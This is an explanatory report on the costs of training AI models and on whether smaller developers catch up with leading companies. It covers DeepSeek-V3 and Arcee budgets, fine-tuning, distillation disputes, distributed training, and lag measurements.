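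Better data may help small models more than large ones. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one can absorb almost any text and needs so much that strict filtering would leave too little. Multiplying their two figures gives a reduction in compute of about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. This is probably the best available guide to what a small team gains from public pretraining methods, though it leaves out reinforcement learning and comes from runs of at most 10^19 FLOP.

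*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms don't help a developer until it has enough compute to use them. It also offers a more hopeful explanation for the pattern, which is that researchers may have focused on methods that suit large runs because they expected budgets to keep growing. If so, there may be useful methods for small runs that nobody has looked for very hard.

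Scale-dependent training methods help a university group much less than a company such as MiniMax or Z.ai. DeepSeek-R1's training run was within a factor of 25 of 10^26 FLOP, so companies that train at that scale should get most of the benefit. A university group that pretrains with 10^20 FLOP may get very little. If it adapts an open-weight model instead, it benefits from the efficiency gains of the model's developer.

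### Methods that developers keep secret

Smaller developers can only use the methods they know about. The recipes and data collections that Patel and Han tested were all public. Leading companies publish much less about their methods, and they usually keep even the size of their training runs secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing Anthropic's figures had a competitive downside. He also said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it cannot see their data.

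METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the clearest evidence of this secrecy. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Some of the cuts may not have concerned training methods, because the evidence METR reviewed also included staffing data and the performance of unreleased models.

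Outsiders cannot tell how far secret training methods are ahead of public ones. Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies, and guesses that the companies calculate these figures by estimating how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's model. Because this year's model usually comes from a larger training run, part of the gain may depend on the run's scale. In Davidson's invented example, a threefold gain measured this way shrinks to 2.5-fold when both sets of methods use last year's compute. A follower that learned every secret but trained at a smaller scale would therefore still save less compute than the leader.

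### Rising rents against better methods

The savings from better chips and better methods multiply. New chips gave about 49% more performance per dollar each year through 2025. For a developer that buys its chips, the cost of a given ability therefore falls by a factor of about 4.5 each year if methods improve threefold annually, and by a factor of about nine if they improve sixfold.

Developers that rented H100s in the winter of 2025–26 had the two effects working against each other. The rent on a one-year contract rose by 38% in about half a year. If methods improve by a factor *g* each year, they improve by √g in half a year, so:

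new cost ÷ old cost = 1.38 ÷ √g

At the old rent, a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $12 million. This is the cost of reaching the same ability half a year later, at the higher rent:

| Yearly gain in methods | FLOP needed | Cost | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 × 10^24 | $16.5 million | +38% |
| 1.9-fold (public methods, small runs) | 7.3 × 10^24 | $12.0 million | about 0% |
| 3-fold | 5.8 × 10^24 | $9.5 million | −20% |
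| 6-fold | 4.1 × 10^24 | $6.7 million | −44% |
| 16-fold (low estimate for catching up) | 2.5 × 10^24 | $4.1 million | −65% |

Methods have to improve about 1.9-fold a year to offset a rent increase of that size. Patel and Han's results imply about that rate for small runs with public methods, and most estimates for larger models are well above it. So the shortage probably slowed the fall in the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability but didn't stop it, except perhaps for small teams that pretrain their own models.

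The table assumes that the developer learns of each improvement as soon as someone finds it. If a leader keeps a method secret for those six months and nobody else discovers it, the follower pays closer to $16.5 million.

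## How smaller teams build capable models and what it costs them

A smaller developer has four main ways to build a capable model. It can train one from scratch, train someone else's open-weight model further, distil a stronger model, or pool chips at several sites. Renting chips for a final training run from scratch usually costs millions of dollars, while a useful round of further training can cost a few thousand. The best-known figure for a final run is the $5.6 million that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for its V3 model, which is probably only a small part of the model's total cost.

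### Training from scratch

The developer gathers and filters trillions of tokens of text, chooses a design and tests it on small models. It then pretrains the full model on a thousand or more linked chips, and afterwards trains it to handle long documents, follow instructions and reason. Something usually goes wrong along the way. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, gives the example of Meta's 54-day run for the largest Llama 3 model, during which training stopped unexpectedly 419 times. Faulty chips or chip memory caused more than half of the stoppages.

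The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks down the company's bill, assuming that an H800 rents for $2 an hour:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Instruction and reasoning training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek had 2,048 of these chips, so pretraining took about 54 days.

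The hours are believable. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. At six FLOP per parameter per token, pretraining took

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour, or 35% of the H800's top speed on 16-bit numbers. This rate is high but achievable, especially since DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles faster. A separate calculation in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted 2.5 million chip-hours.

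Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU hours on the more powerful H100, eleven times as many, according to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025). Most of the difference comes from Llama's dense design.

### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek said its figure excludes earlier research and test runs on designs, methods and data. The figure also leaves out salaries, the cost of collecting the text, and the cost of earlier models that V3 depended on. DeepSeek had already proved V3's two main design features in V2, and V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in the DeepSeek-R1 series.

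The $5.6 million also excludes the price of buying the cluster. Epoch AI uses a 2025 price of $26,000 for an H100, and at that price 2,048 chips would cost $53 million before servers and networking. Adding the two figures would double-count the chips, because the $5.6 million already includes assumed rent for using them during the run. But a company that wants its own cluster has to spend the $53 million before it can start training.

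DeepSeek's report doesn't give the total cost of developing V3, so any estimate has to rely on figures from other companies. At OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of R&D compute spending. If DeepSeek's share fell in that range, V3 needed $25–58 million of R&D compute, plus salaries and data.

In early 2026 the American start-up Arcee AI released Trinity Large, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for each token. VentureBeat reported that Arcee had raised just under $50 million and committed $20 million of it to a single 33-day run. The company says in Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models* that the $20 million covered the full cost of four models over six months, including salaries, data and storage.

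Arcee's account, in which $20 million was the total cost and not the cost of the training run alone, is more plausible. The run used 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips for a total of 1.6 million chip-hours, so if it had cost $20 million, Arcee would have paid more than $12 per chip-hour. At a more likely $3–5, the run cost $5–8 million, or between a quarter and two-fifths of the total. If the training run made up the same share of DeepSeek-V3's full cost, V3 would have cost $14–23 million.

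DeepSeek probably spent more than that, because it invented more of its own methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) traced 17 innovations used in V3 and found that DeepSeek had developed five of them. The most reasonable guess for the full cost is tens of millions of dollars, which is several times the famous figure but still far below what a leading developer spends.

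### Other recent budgets

Non-profit and public developers have trained their own models for similar amounts. The chip-hours for Olmo and Apertus come from Lu and colleagues, and the FLOP column applies the same rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token:

| Model | Developer | Training FLOP | Chip-hours | Chip rent for the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Allen Institute for AI | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.4 million (H100) | $2.75 million |
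| Trinity Large | Arcee AI | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.6 million (B300) | $5–8 million at $3–5 an hour |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.8 million (H800) | $5.6 million |
| Apertus-70B | Swiss public project | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6 million (H200) | $12 million at $2 an hour |

Apertus took the most compute of the four, but that does not make it the best. It is a dense model, so each token takes more compute to process.

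The best figures for the Chinese companies that now publish strong open-weight models come from stock-market filings and cover a year of releases. Multiplying each company's R&D compute spending by the share that went to final runs gives about $32 million for MiniMax and $27 million for Z.ai, each enough to pay for five or six runs like V3's. OpenAI spent about $480 million on final runs in 2024.

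### Why followers still pay for experiments

A company that copies others should be able to skip many experiments, because it can learn from papers, rumours and rivals' models, or simply from knowing that something is possible. Denain and Wu reasoned that such companies should therefore spend a larger share of their research compute on final training runs. MiniMax's 22.6% fits that prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% does not. Z.ai's true share may be even lower, because its R&D figure leaves out hardware the company owns. The data cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, so it remains unclear whether the prediction holds.

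Copying also takes time. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep advancing in the meantime. In practice, the company would also need time to work out which details of the method matter.

Researchers disagree about how much compute it takes to find new methods. Barnett estimated that about half of 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 could have been developed on no more than eight H100s. That is encouraging for small teams, but the estimate counts only published experiments and leaves out failures and later tests at full scale. Josephson's team found that three improvements that work at any size together cut the compute needed for a small model by about 3.5-fold. But Josephson also argues that the largest gains, such as the Transformer's, came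 mainly in large runs.

The two findings are compatible, because Barnett counts every innovation equally and Josephson weights them by how much they saved. A team with eight chips can make useful discoveries, but it is much less likely to establish that a method will work in a run of 10^24 FLOP, which a company needs to know before it spends half its funding on such a run.

### Further training of an open-weight model

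Most small teams avoid this problem by starting from a model that someone else has already paid to train. They download the weights and continue pretraining on text from the field or language they care about. Then they train the model on example questions with good answers, and sometimes add reinforcement learning.

Singapore's government-funded SEA-LION project did this to improve a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in Southeast Asian languages. According to Lu and colleagues, the team trained it on another 200 billion tokens and nearly 17 million pairs of instructions and answers. This took about 76,000 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $150,000 at $2 an hour. Meta had used about 6.4 million chip-hours to train a Llama 3 model of the same size, so SEA-LION's additional training took a little over 1% as much compute.

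A method called LoRA lets developers train an existing model further on much less hardware. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. Suppose one layer is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, 16.8 million in all. LoRA adds two narrow grids, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, whose product has the same shape as the layer. The developer trains only the 131,000 numbers in these two grids, less than 1% of the number in the layer, so training needs far less memory.

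Reinforcement learning can be affordable too. MiniMax spent $0.53 million on this stage for its M1 reasoning model, using 512 H800s for three weeks. As with V3, the published figure covers only one stage of training. MiniMax had first continued pretraining the underlying model on 7.5 trillion tokens, which takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP by the six-FLOP rule. If the GPUs ran at 25% of top speed and cost $2 an hour each, that added about $4.6 million.

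The method works best when the original model is good at nearly everything the team needs. A team rarely knows exactly what text the original developer used to train the model, so it may not understand why the model fails at something. The team also depends on that developer to keep publishing new models under a usable licence. Further training can also weaken the safeguards that came with the weights.

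### Distillation

A developer distils a stronger model by sending it many questions, keeping the good answers and training its own model on them. The stronger model can also write practice tasks or grade the weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

A small team could train a model on a million answers from DeepSeek's V4 Pro for about $22,000. In late 2026, V4 Pro cost $3.96 per million tokens of output at peak times, according to *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026), so a million answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost about $20,000. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on those 5 billion tokens takes about 10^21 FLOP, or some 1,100 H100 hours, which adds about $2,200. The team would still need a decent model to train and permission to use the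 answers.

American companies say Chinese rivals have distilled their models on a large scale without permission. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these and DeepSeek for 150,000. According to Lawfare, Anthropic told American lawmakers in June that people linked to Alibaba had collected another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks.

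Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports much larger numbers. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and more than 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation at the end of September.

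The American government has taken the companies' side. In Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House official Michael Kratsios argued that abilities gained through distillation may not last as American companies get better at blocking it. According to CyberScoop, the National Security Agency and two other agencies in September called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy.

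The three companies that Anthropic named in February had not responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. China's Ministry of Commerce did answer the agencies. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, the ministry called the charges groundless and said that distillation is a neutral technique used around the world and that American companies have distilled Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese companies. In the same newspaper, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of the Intelligence Industry Research Institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

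The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The ministry defends distillation in general, while Anthropic accepts that distillation itself is legitimate but objects to fake accounts, stolen payment details and breaches of its terms. Anthropic's evidence is detailed, but it comes from the company's own records, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China.

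Even if the counts are right, they do not show how much the exchanges improved the Chinese models. Anthropic says some were requests from Moonshot's and DeepSeek's own customers, which the companies secretly passed to Claude. It says Moonshot saved at least some of these for training, but not how many. Assuming an average of 2,000 tokens each, the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba would total about 300 billion tokens, or 2% of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Distillation on that scale could save a company a lot of work on reasoning and coding, but it could not replace pretraining. The agencies' word "core" seems too strong for companies that still spend well over $100 million a year on research compute.

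Distillation also makes a developer vulnerable to the stronger model's owner, who can close the developer's accounts, hide more of the model's reasoning or sue. Anthropic says the original model's safeguards do not carry over to the new model.

### Training spread over many sites

A team can train a model across several sites without very fast connections between all its chips. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it separately on its own share of the data. After many steps, the sites average their changes and continue from the same updated model. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo is the best-known version of this method.

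Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers. A copy takes up 20 gigabytes, and sending it over a one-gigabit internet connection takes 160 seconds. If a training step takes ten seconds and the sites training the model exchange results after every step, their chips sit idle 94% of the time, compared with 3% if they exchange results every 500 steps.

The start-up Prime Intellect trained a model of that size, INTELLECT-1, across three continents in 2024. Training it on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. With H100s running at 25% of their top speed, such a run would take 67,000 GPU hours and cost about $94,000 at $1.40 an hour, the price on the cheapest online marketplaces in July 2026. DeepSeek-V3 took 55 times as much compute. Because INTELLECT-1 is two years old, it shows only a minimum for what the method can do today.

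Training over many sites lets a team use cheap, scattered chips that would otherwise be no good for pretraining, but it doesn't reduce the number of FLOP. The copies of the model also drift apart between exchanges, sites drop out, and every site needs enough memory for the whole model. Reinforcement learning should be easier to spread out, because separate machines can generate attempts and send back only text. For pretraining a large model, a single cluster is still the safer choice. Prime Intellect also supplied Arcee's chips, according to Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview*, and Arcee trained Trinity Large on one cluster of 2,048.

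### What cheap training does not supply

Engineers who have trained a large model before are scarce, and leading companies pay them extraordinary salaries. Lu and colleagues warn that losing one lead architect can delay a project by months. Skill also directly affects the cost of training. DeepSeek got about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per H800 hour, while Arcee got about 0.8 × 10^18 per B300 hour, even though the B300 is at least twice as fast. DeepSeek's use of 8-bit numbers explains some of the gap, and Arcee was among the first to train at this scale on a new chip. Still, inexperience can easily cancel out the advantage of cheaper or faster chips.

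Anyone can download public text for free, but a company with many users also has their questions, corrections and complaints. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and the phone maker Xiaomi fed their own users' conversations into Claude to produce training data, which suggests that such conversations are valuable. Material is scarcer for small languages. The SEA-LION team had to build its own tests because no good ones existed for Lao or Khmer.

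Reinforcement learning requires environments, each consisting of a task, software for the model to work in and a reliable way to check the result. A useful collection contains tens of thousands of tasks, and building them takes people or a strong model. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help develop its environments. The training also uses chips inefficiently, because the model spends much of its time writing out attempts. Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning achieves 5–20% of a chip's top speed, compared with 15–35% for pretraining. At 10%, a FLOP costs two and a half times as much as at 25%.

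Then the developer has to run the model for its users. V3's weights take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs at least nine chips, which in practice means two servers of eight. At $2 an hour per chip, keeping one copy running costs about $280,000 a year, and a popular service needs many copies. A developer that publishes its weights can leave this to cloud companies, but it gives up most of the revenue and the user data.

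Leading developers have large expenses besides training. Epoch AI calculates from press reports that Anthropic's expenses in 2025 were about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training.

### What each kind of developer can build

A university group that rents eight H100s for two weeks gets about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP for as little as $3,800. Under the Chinchilla rule of roughly 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to pretrain a model with 4.5 billion parameters on 90 billion tokens. That model would be useful for studying how models learn but far weaker than models anyone can download for free. The group would usually do better to use the same compute to train an existing 8-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens of specialised text.

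Groups of this size can also do ambitious research in narrow fields. In the virtual cell project, AI agents under human direction spent a month developing models of how cells behave. The project cost roughly $7,400, including 2,020 chip-hours at an assumed $2 each and about $3,300 for the use of DeepSeek's models. On average, only three of the eight chips on its machine were busy. If the team had paid for all eight the whole time, the chips would have cost about $11,400 instead of $4,040.

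A start-up or non-profit with $3–20 million to spend can train a general model of its own, as the Allen Institute and Arcee have. The Decoder describes Arcee's later reasoning version of Trinity as an attempt to compete with Claude Opus on agent tasks. A company in Arcee's position can afford perhaps two such projects before it must raise more money, so it will mostly rely on methods others have already tested.

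Second-tier companies such as MiniMax and Z.ai can train several large models a year, run long rounds of reinforcement learning and pay for their own experiments. Their models can be strong enough to worry the leading companies. Ruberry reports that Anthropic warned in September 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking.

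## Whether smaller developers catch up with the leaders

In most comparisons from 2026, the best open-weight models were about four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and the lag has not clearly shrunk since 2023. Most of these open-weight models come from Chinese companies with far less compute than the American leaders. A developer that trained its own models on a fixed budget would instead fall further behind each year, though its models might still become good enough for many uses.

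### Two effects of falling costs

As compute costs fall, a given ability takes less money to develop (the access effect) and a given budget buys a better model (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues analyze how the combination affects developers of different sizes.

Suppose that nobody can yet build a model with some ability X, and that three developers have fixed budgets of $100 million, $10 million and $10,000. The richest reaches X first. On a low estimate of progress in methods, the cost of a given ability fell 4.5-fold a year for chip buyers through 2025. At that rate, the second developer reaches X about a year and a half after the first, and the third about six years after the first. If the cost falls ninefold a year, the delays are about one year and about four years. When the second developer reaches X, the richest is still ahead, because its $100 million then buys ten times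 as much effective compute as X requires.

The lag in this example stays constant because the ratio between the budgets stays constant. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect cheaper compute to bring a wider variety of products but often little extra competition for the leaders. Smaller companies may have to specialise, and some had already built models that were worse than GPT-4 overall but better at finance, coding assistance or role-play.

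### When a lead is worth more or less

Some abilities appear quite suddenly as performance improves. A model that can barely write a coherent sentence is useless as a chatbot, but a somewhat better one can support a product. Pilz and colleagues point out that only the leaders can use such an ability at first, so they face little competition until costs fall further.

In other tasks, performance reaches a ceiling. Programs could recognise handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a company that spends more on the problem today gains almost nothing. A device that responds to a fixed list of voice commands has a practical ceiling, because learning rare words would not make it more useful. Once the leader reaches the ceiling, followers catch up as their costs fall. The leader may still keep its customers, for example by building its model into office software that people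 find hard to leave.

A small lead matters most in a direct contest. A trading program that is slightly faster than its rivals can take most of the profit, and the better legal argument wins the whole case. In such fields the leader could keep winning even after its performance lead becomes tiny.

### Growing budgets, secret methods and borrowed models

Investment by AI companies rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and the largest companies accounted for most of the increase. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train in 2023, about twenty times as much as GPT-3 had three years earlier. If each year the leader's budget grows fourfold and the cost of reaching a given ability falls 4.5-fold, a follower with a fixed budget falls almost six months further behind every year.

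The better-funded followers are growing too, and they can raise money for chips in ways a university group cannot. Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 to about $65 billion in July, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The company's revenue has doubled every year since 2022.

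Pilz and colleagues also first assume that every developer benefits equally from better methods, then drop the assumption. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and training in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4. Methods now spread mainly when employees change jobs, someone leaks them or another team has the same idea. This favours the leaders, and so does the lower price that companies designing their own chips probably pay for compute.

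Their last simplification, that developers can use only models they train themselves, makes followers look weaker than they are. In the example above, the person with $10,000 would have to wait only until somebody published a model with ability X, rather than six years.

Distillation narrows the gap further. A joint report by US House committees, including the Homeland Security Committee (2026), found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models", but nobody has measured how much distillation contributes. A company that relies on distillation also has to wait until the stronger model is available to copy.

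### The case that diminishing returns close the gap

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that smaller developers will catch up even if the leaders' budgets keep growing exponentially. A "meek" model is one trained or run on a small budget.

They measure performance by loss, which is low when a model predicts text well. For each token in a test text, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and then the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss is the average. Gundlach and colleagues use a formula based on the Chinchilla research:

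L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

*C* is effective compute in FLOP. The loss can't fall below 1.7 with any amount of compute, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest of the loss shrinks by 30% with every tenfold increase in compute, so going from 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP lowers the loss by about 0.26, but from 10^25 to 10^26 by only 0.04.

Each year, chips deliver 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better methods multiply effective compute by 2.8, an estimate from the lower end of the published range. The effective compute of a small developer with a fixed budget therefore grows 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92-fold a year. The leader also increases its investment 3.57-fold a year, which is the fivefold yearly growth of the largest training runs between 2010 and 2022 divided by the 1.4 for chips. Its effective compute therefore grows 14-fold a year.

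Both begin with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 FLOP:

| Year | Small developer's effective compute | Leader's effective compute | Small developer's loss | Leader's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^20 | 10^20 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.9 × 10^20 | 1.4 × 10^21 | 2.39 | 2.27 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | 9.1 × 10^21 | 6.0 × 10^23 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 8.6 × 10^25 | 2.9 × 10^31 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
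| 20 | 7.3 × 10^31 | 8.3 × 10^42 | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.01 |

The leader pulls ahead at first because extra compute still lowers its loss a great deal. After 3.3 years, its loss is so close to the floor that further spending barely reduces it, while cheaper chips and better methods keep improving the small developer's model.

The timing of the peak depends on the growth rates and the exponent, and not on the starting budget:

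peak year = ln(ln 14 ÷ ln 3.92) ÷ (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3

A company that was level with the leader at 10^24 FLOP and then kept its budget fixed would also be furthest behind after 3.3 years, but by only 0.05. Year 0 is the year the small budget was enough to build a leading model. For $1,000 that was around 2017, so by this estimate the gap has been closing since about 2020.

The small developer falls further behind in time even as the gap in loss narrows. In year 10 it matches the leader's model from year 5.2, a lag of 4.8 years. In year 20 it matches the leader's model from year 10.4, a lag of 9.6 years, though its loss is by then nearly the same as the leader's.

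### How far to trust the loss calculation

The last row of the table is unrealistic, because by year 20 the leader would be spending about $113 trillion on a training run, roughly the world's yearly economic output. The argument still mostly holds, since a leader that spends less loses its advantage sooner. If the leader stopped increasing its budget after year 5, the gap in year 10 would be 0.06 instead of 0.09.

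The exponent matters more. With an older estimate of 0.057, extra compute keeps helping for longer, and Gundlach and colleagues put the peak at about ten years.

It is also hard to know what a small difference in loss means in practice. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal judge would need to identify the better model with 95% confidence:

tokens needed ≈ 2.65 ÷ gap

The judge needs about 13 tokens at the peak. In year 20 it needs about 220, or a couple of paragraphs, and a human would need far more. But some tokens matter more than others. Only a tiny share of human writing involves arithmetic, so a model that cannot add does only slightly worse on average, even though it is useless for accounts.

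The most serious weakness is that the formula describes a model that learns to predict a fixed body of human text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning and artificial data, which can teach a model things that the text doesn't contain. Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether their argument holds for these methods. Leading companies have shifted more of their effort to them, so the calculation covers less of what those companies do than it would have in 2022.

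The evidence they collected is mixed. They compared models that cost users $0.50 to $1 per million tokens with the best models at any price, and found that scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, had converged quickly. This comparison covers the models customers can use, and those improve whenever a large company releases a cheap model. For developers who train their own models, they had only parameter counts as a rough stand-in for training compute. By that measure, the gap looked constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive.

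### Scores with a maximum and measures without one

A year later, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), a team that included all three authors, showed in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that whether the gap closes depends on the measure. They proved that it always closes eventually on a bounded measure, one with a maximum, such as a percentage score, because both developers approach the same limit. On an unbounded measure, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log *C*, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The proof requires the measure to grow fairly smoothly.

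The growth rates from the earlier example show where this boundary comes from. After *t* years the leader has multiplied its compute by 14^t and the small developer by 3.92^t. The natural logarithms of these factors are 2.64*t* and 1.37*t*. The difference between them keeps growing, so the gap in a measure that grows like log *C* widens forever. Their ratio is always 1.93, so taking the logarithm again leaves a difference of 0.66, and a measure that grows like log log *C* ends with a fixed gap.

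Log log *C* grows very slowly, from 3.8 to 4.2 as compute *C* rises from 10^20 to 10^30 FLOP. Most unbounded measures in common use grow much faster, so they favour the leader permanently.

Accuracy on a fixed test and the length of task a model can finish are a good example, because both can come from the same underlying error rate. Suppose a task consists of separate steps and the model must get every one right. If it fails at a step with probability ε, then the longest task it completes half the time has about

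n ≈ 0.69 ÷ ε steps

Suppose the leader's model fails at 0.1% of steps and the follower's at 0.2%. They score 99% and 98% on a ten-step test, and the longest tasks they can finish have about 690 and 350 steps. If both developers then cut their error rates to a tenth, the scores become 99.9% and 99.8%, which is practically a tie, but the task lengths become about 6,900 and 3,500 steps. The gap in scores shrinks tenfold while the gap in task length grows tenfold.

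Fogelson and colleagues applied the same idea to METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. They started a leader and a fixed-budget developer level with GPT-4 in March 2023 and assumed that the leader's horizon doubles every seven months. The fixed-budget developer follows the same path at 55% of the speed. Their published formulas give these values:

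| Date | Leader's time horizon | Small developer's time horizon | Leader's success on one-hour tasks | Small developer's success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 3.5 hours | 42 minutes | 75% | 42% |
| March 2029 | 123 hours | 4.9 hours | 98% | 80% |
| March 2033 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | almost 100% | 97% |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. The doubling time is already out of date, since METR estimated it at about 3.6 months in November 2026.

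Which column matters depends on the user. A programmer who checks an AI agent's work every hour will soon find the two models almost equally good, but a company that wants to hand over a six-month project will pay for the leader's model. Similarly, any cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion, so someone who wants a strong opponent doesn't need a supercomputer, but more compute can still decide a match between two chess programs.

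Secret methods delay the follower but don't change these results. As long as some improvements reach everyone, the follower's effective compute keeps growing, and it eventually catches up on every bounded measure. Catching up could take a very long time, and the leader may pull further ahead first.

### When a good alignment score hides growing harm

The same problem affects tests of alignment. A developer might report the percentage of test cases in which its model misbehaves, a figure that cannot fall below zero. The damage from each failure has no such limit, because more capable models can do more harm. Fogelson and colleagues write the expected harm as

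H = ε × r^t

where ε is the rate of misbehaviour and *r* is the yearly growth in the harm that one instance causes. Suppose the rate starts at 8% and the developer halves it every year, while each failure becomes three times as harmful. After four years the model misbehaves in 0.5% of cases. The expected harm is five times what it was at the start.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has a good estimate of *r*, but the example is a reason to be cautious when comparing developers by their scores. A small developer's weak model may misbehave more often than a leader's and still do less damage. Once the small developer builds a model as capable as the leader's current one, a model with the same score will do much more harm.

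Fogelson and colleagues add that if many developers can build highly capable systems, much depends on whether one badly aligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe. If it is, the least careful developer determines the risk. If well-aligned systems can contain a bad one, how careful developers are on average matters more, and having many capable developers could help.

### How researchers measure the lag

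Most measurements of the gap between leading developers and their followers compare closed models with open-weight ones. This is a fair guide to how well-funded followers are doing, because the strongest open-weight models of 2026 came from Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. The split is not exact, since Google and OpenAI have also published open-weight models and Alibaba has kept some of its best models closed. The comparison also doesn't cover teams that pretrain on a few chips.

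Epoch AI found that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best model of any kind. It compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. For each day, it found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it resampled the benchmark results many times and counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of the samples. When the open model's central score had to be strictly higher, the lag was six months.

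CAISI tests the models itself. In April, CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose the benchmarks in advance, and two of them were not public. It then estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's model scored 800 on CAISI's scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high.

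Researchers test models' hacking ability separately because it is dangerous. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, compared open and closed models on short hacking exercises and on longer simulated attacks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* made the same comparison in October using an Epoch AI index. A study summarised in the newsletter *Import AI 452* borrowed the idea of a time horizon, which is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length here means how long a task takes a person, which ten security professionals helped estimate.

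| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| CAISI | General ability, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 6 months |
| *Import AI 452* | Length of hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5 | 5.7 months |
| UK AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
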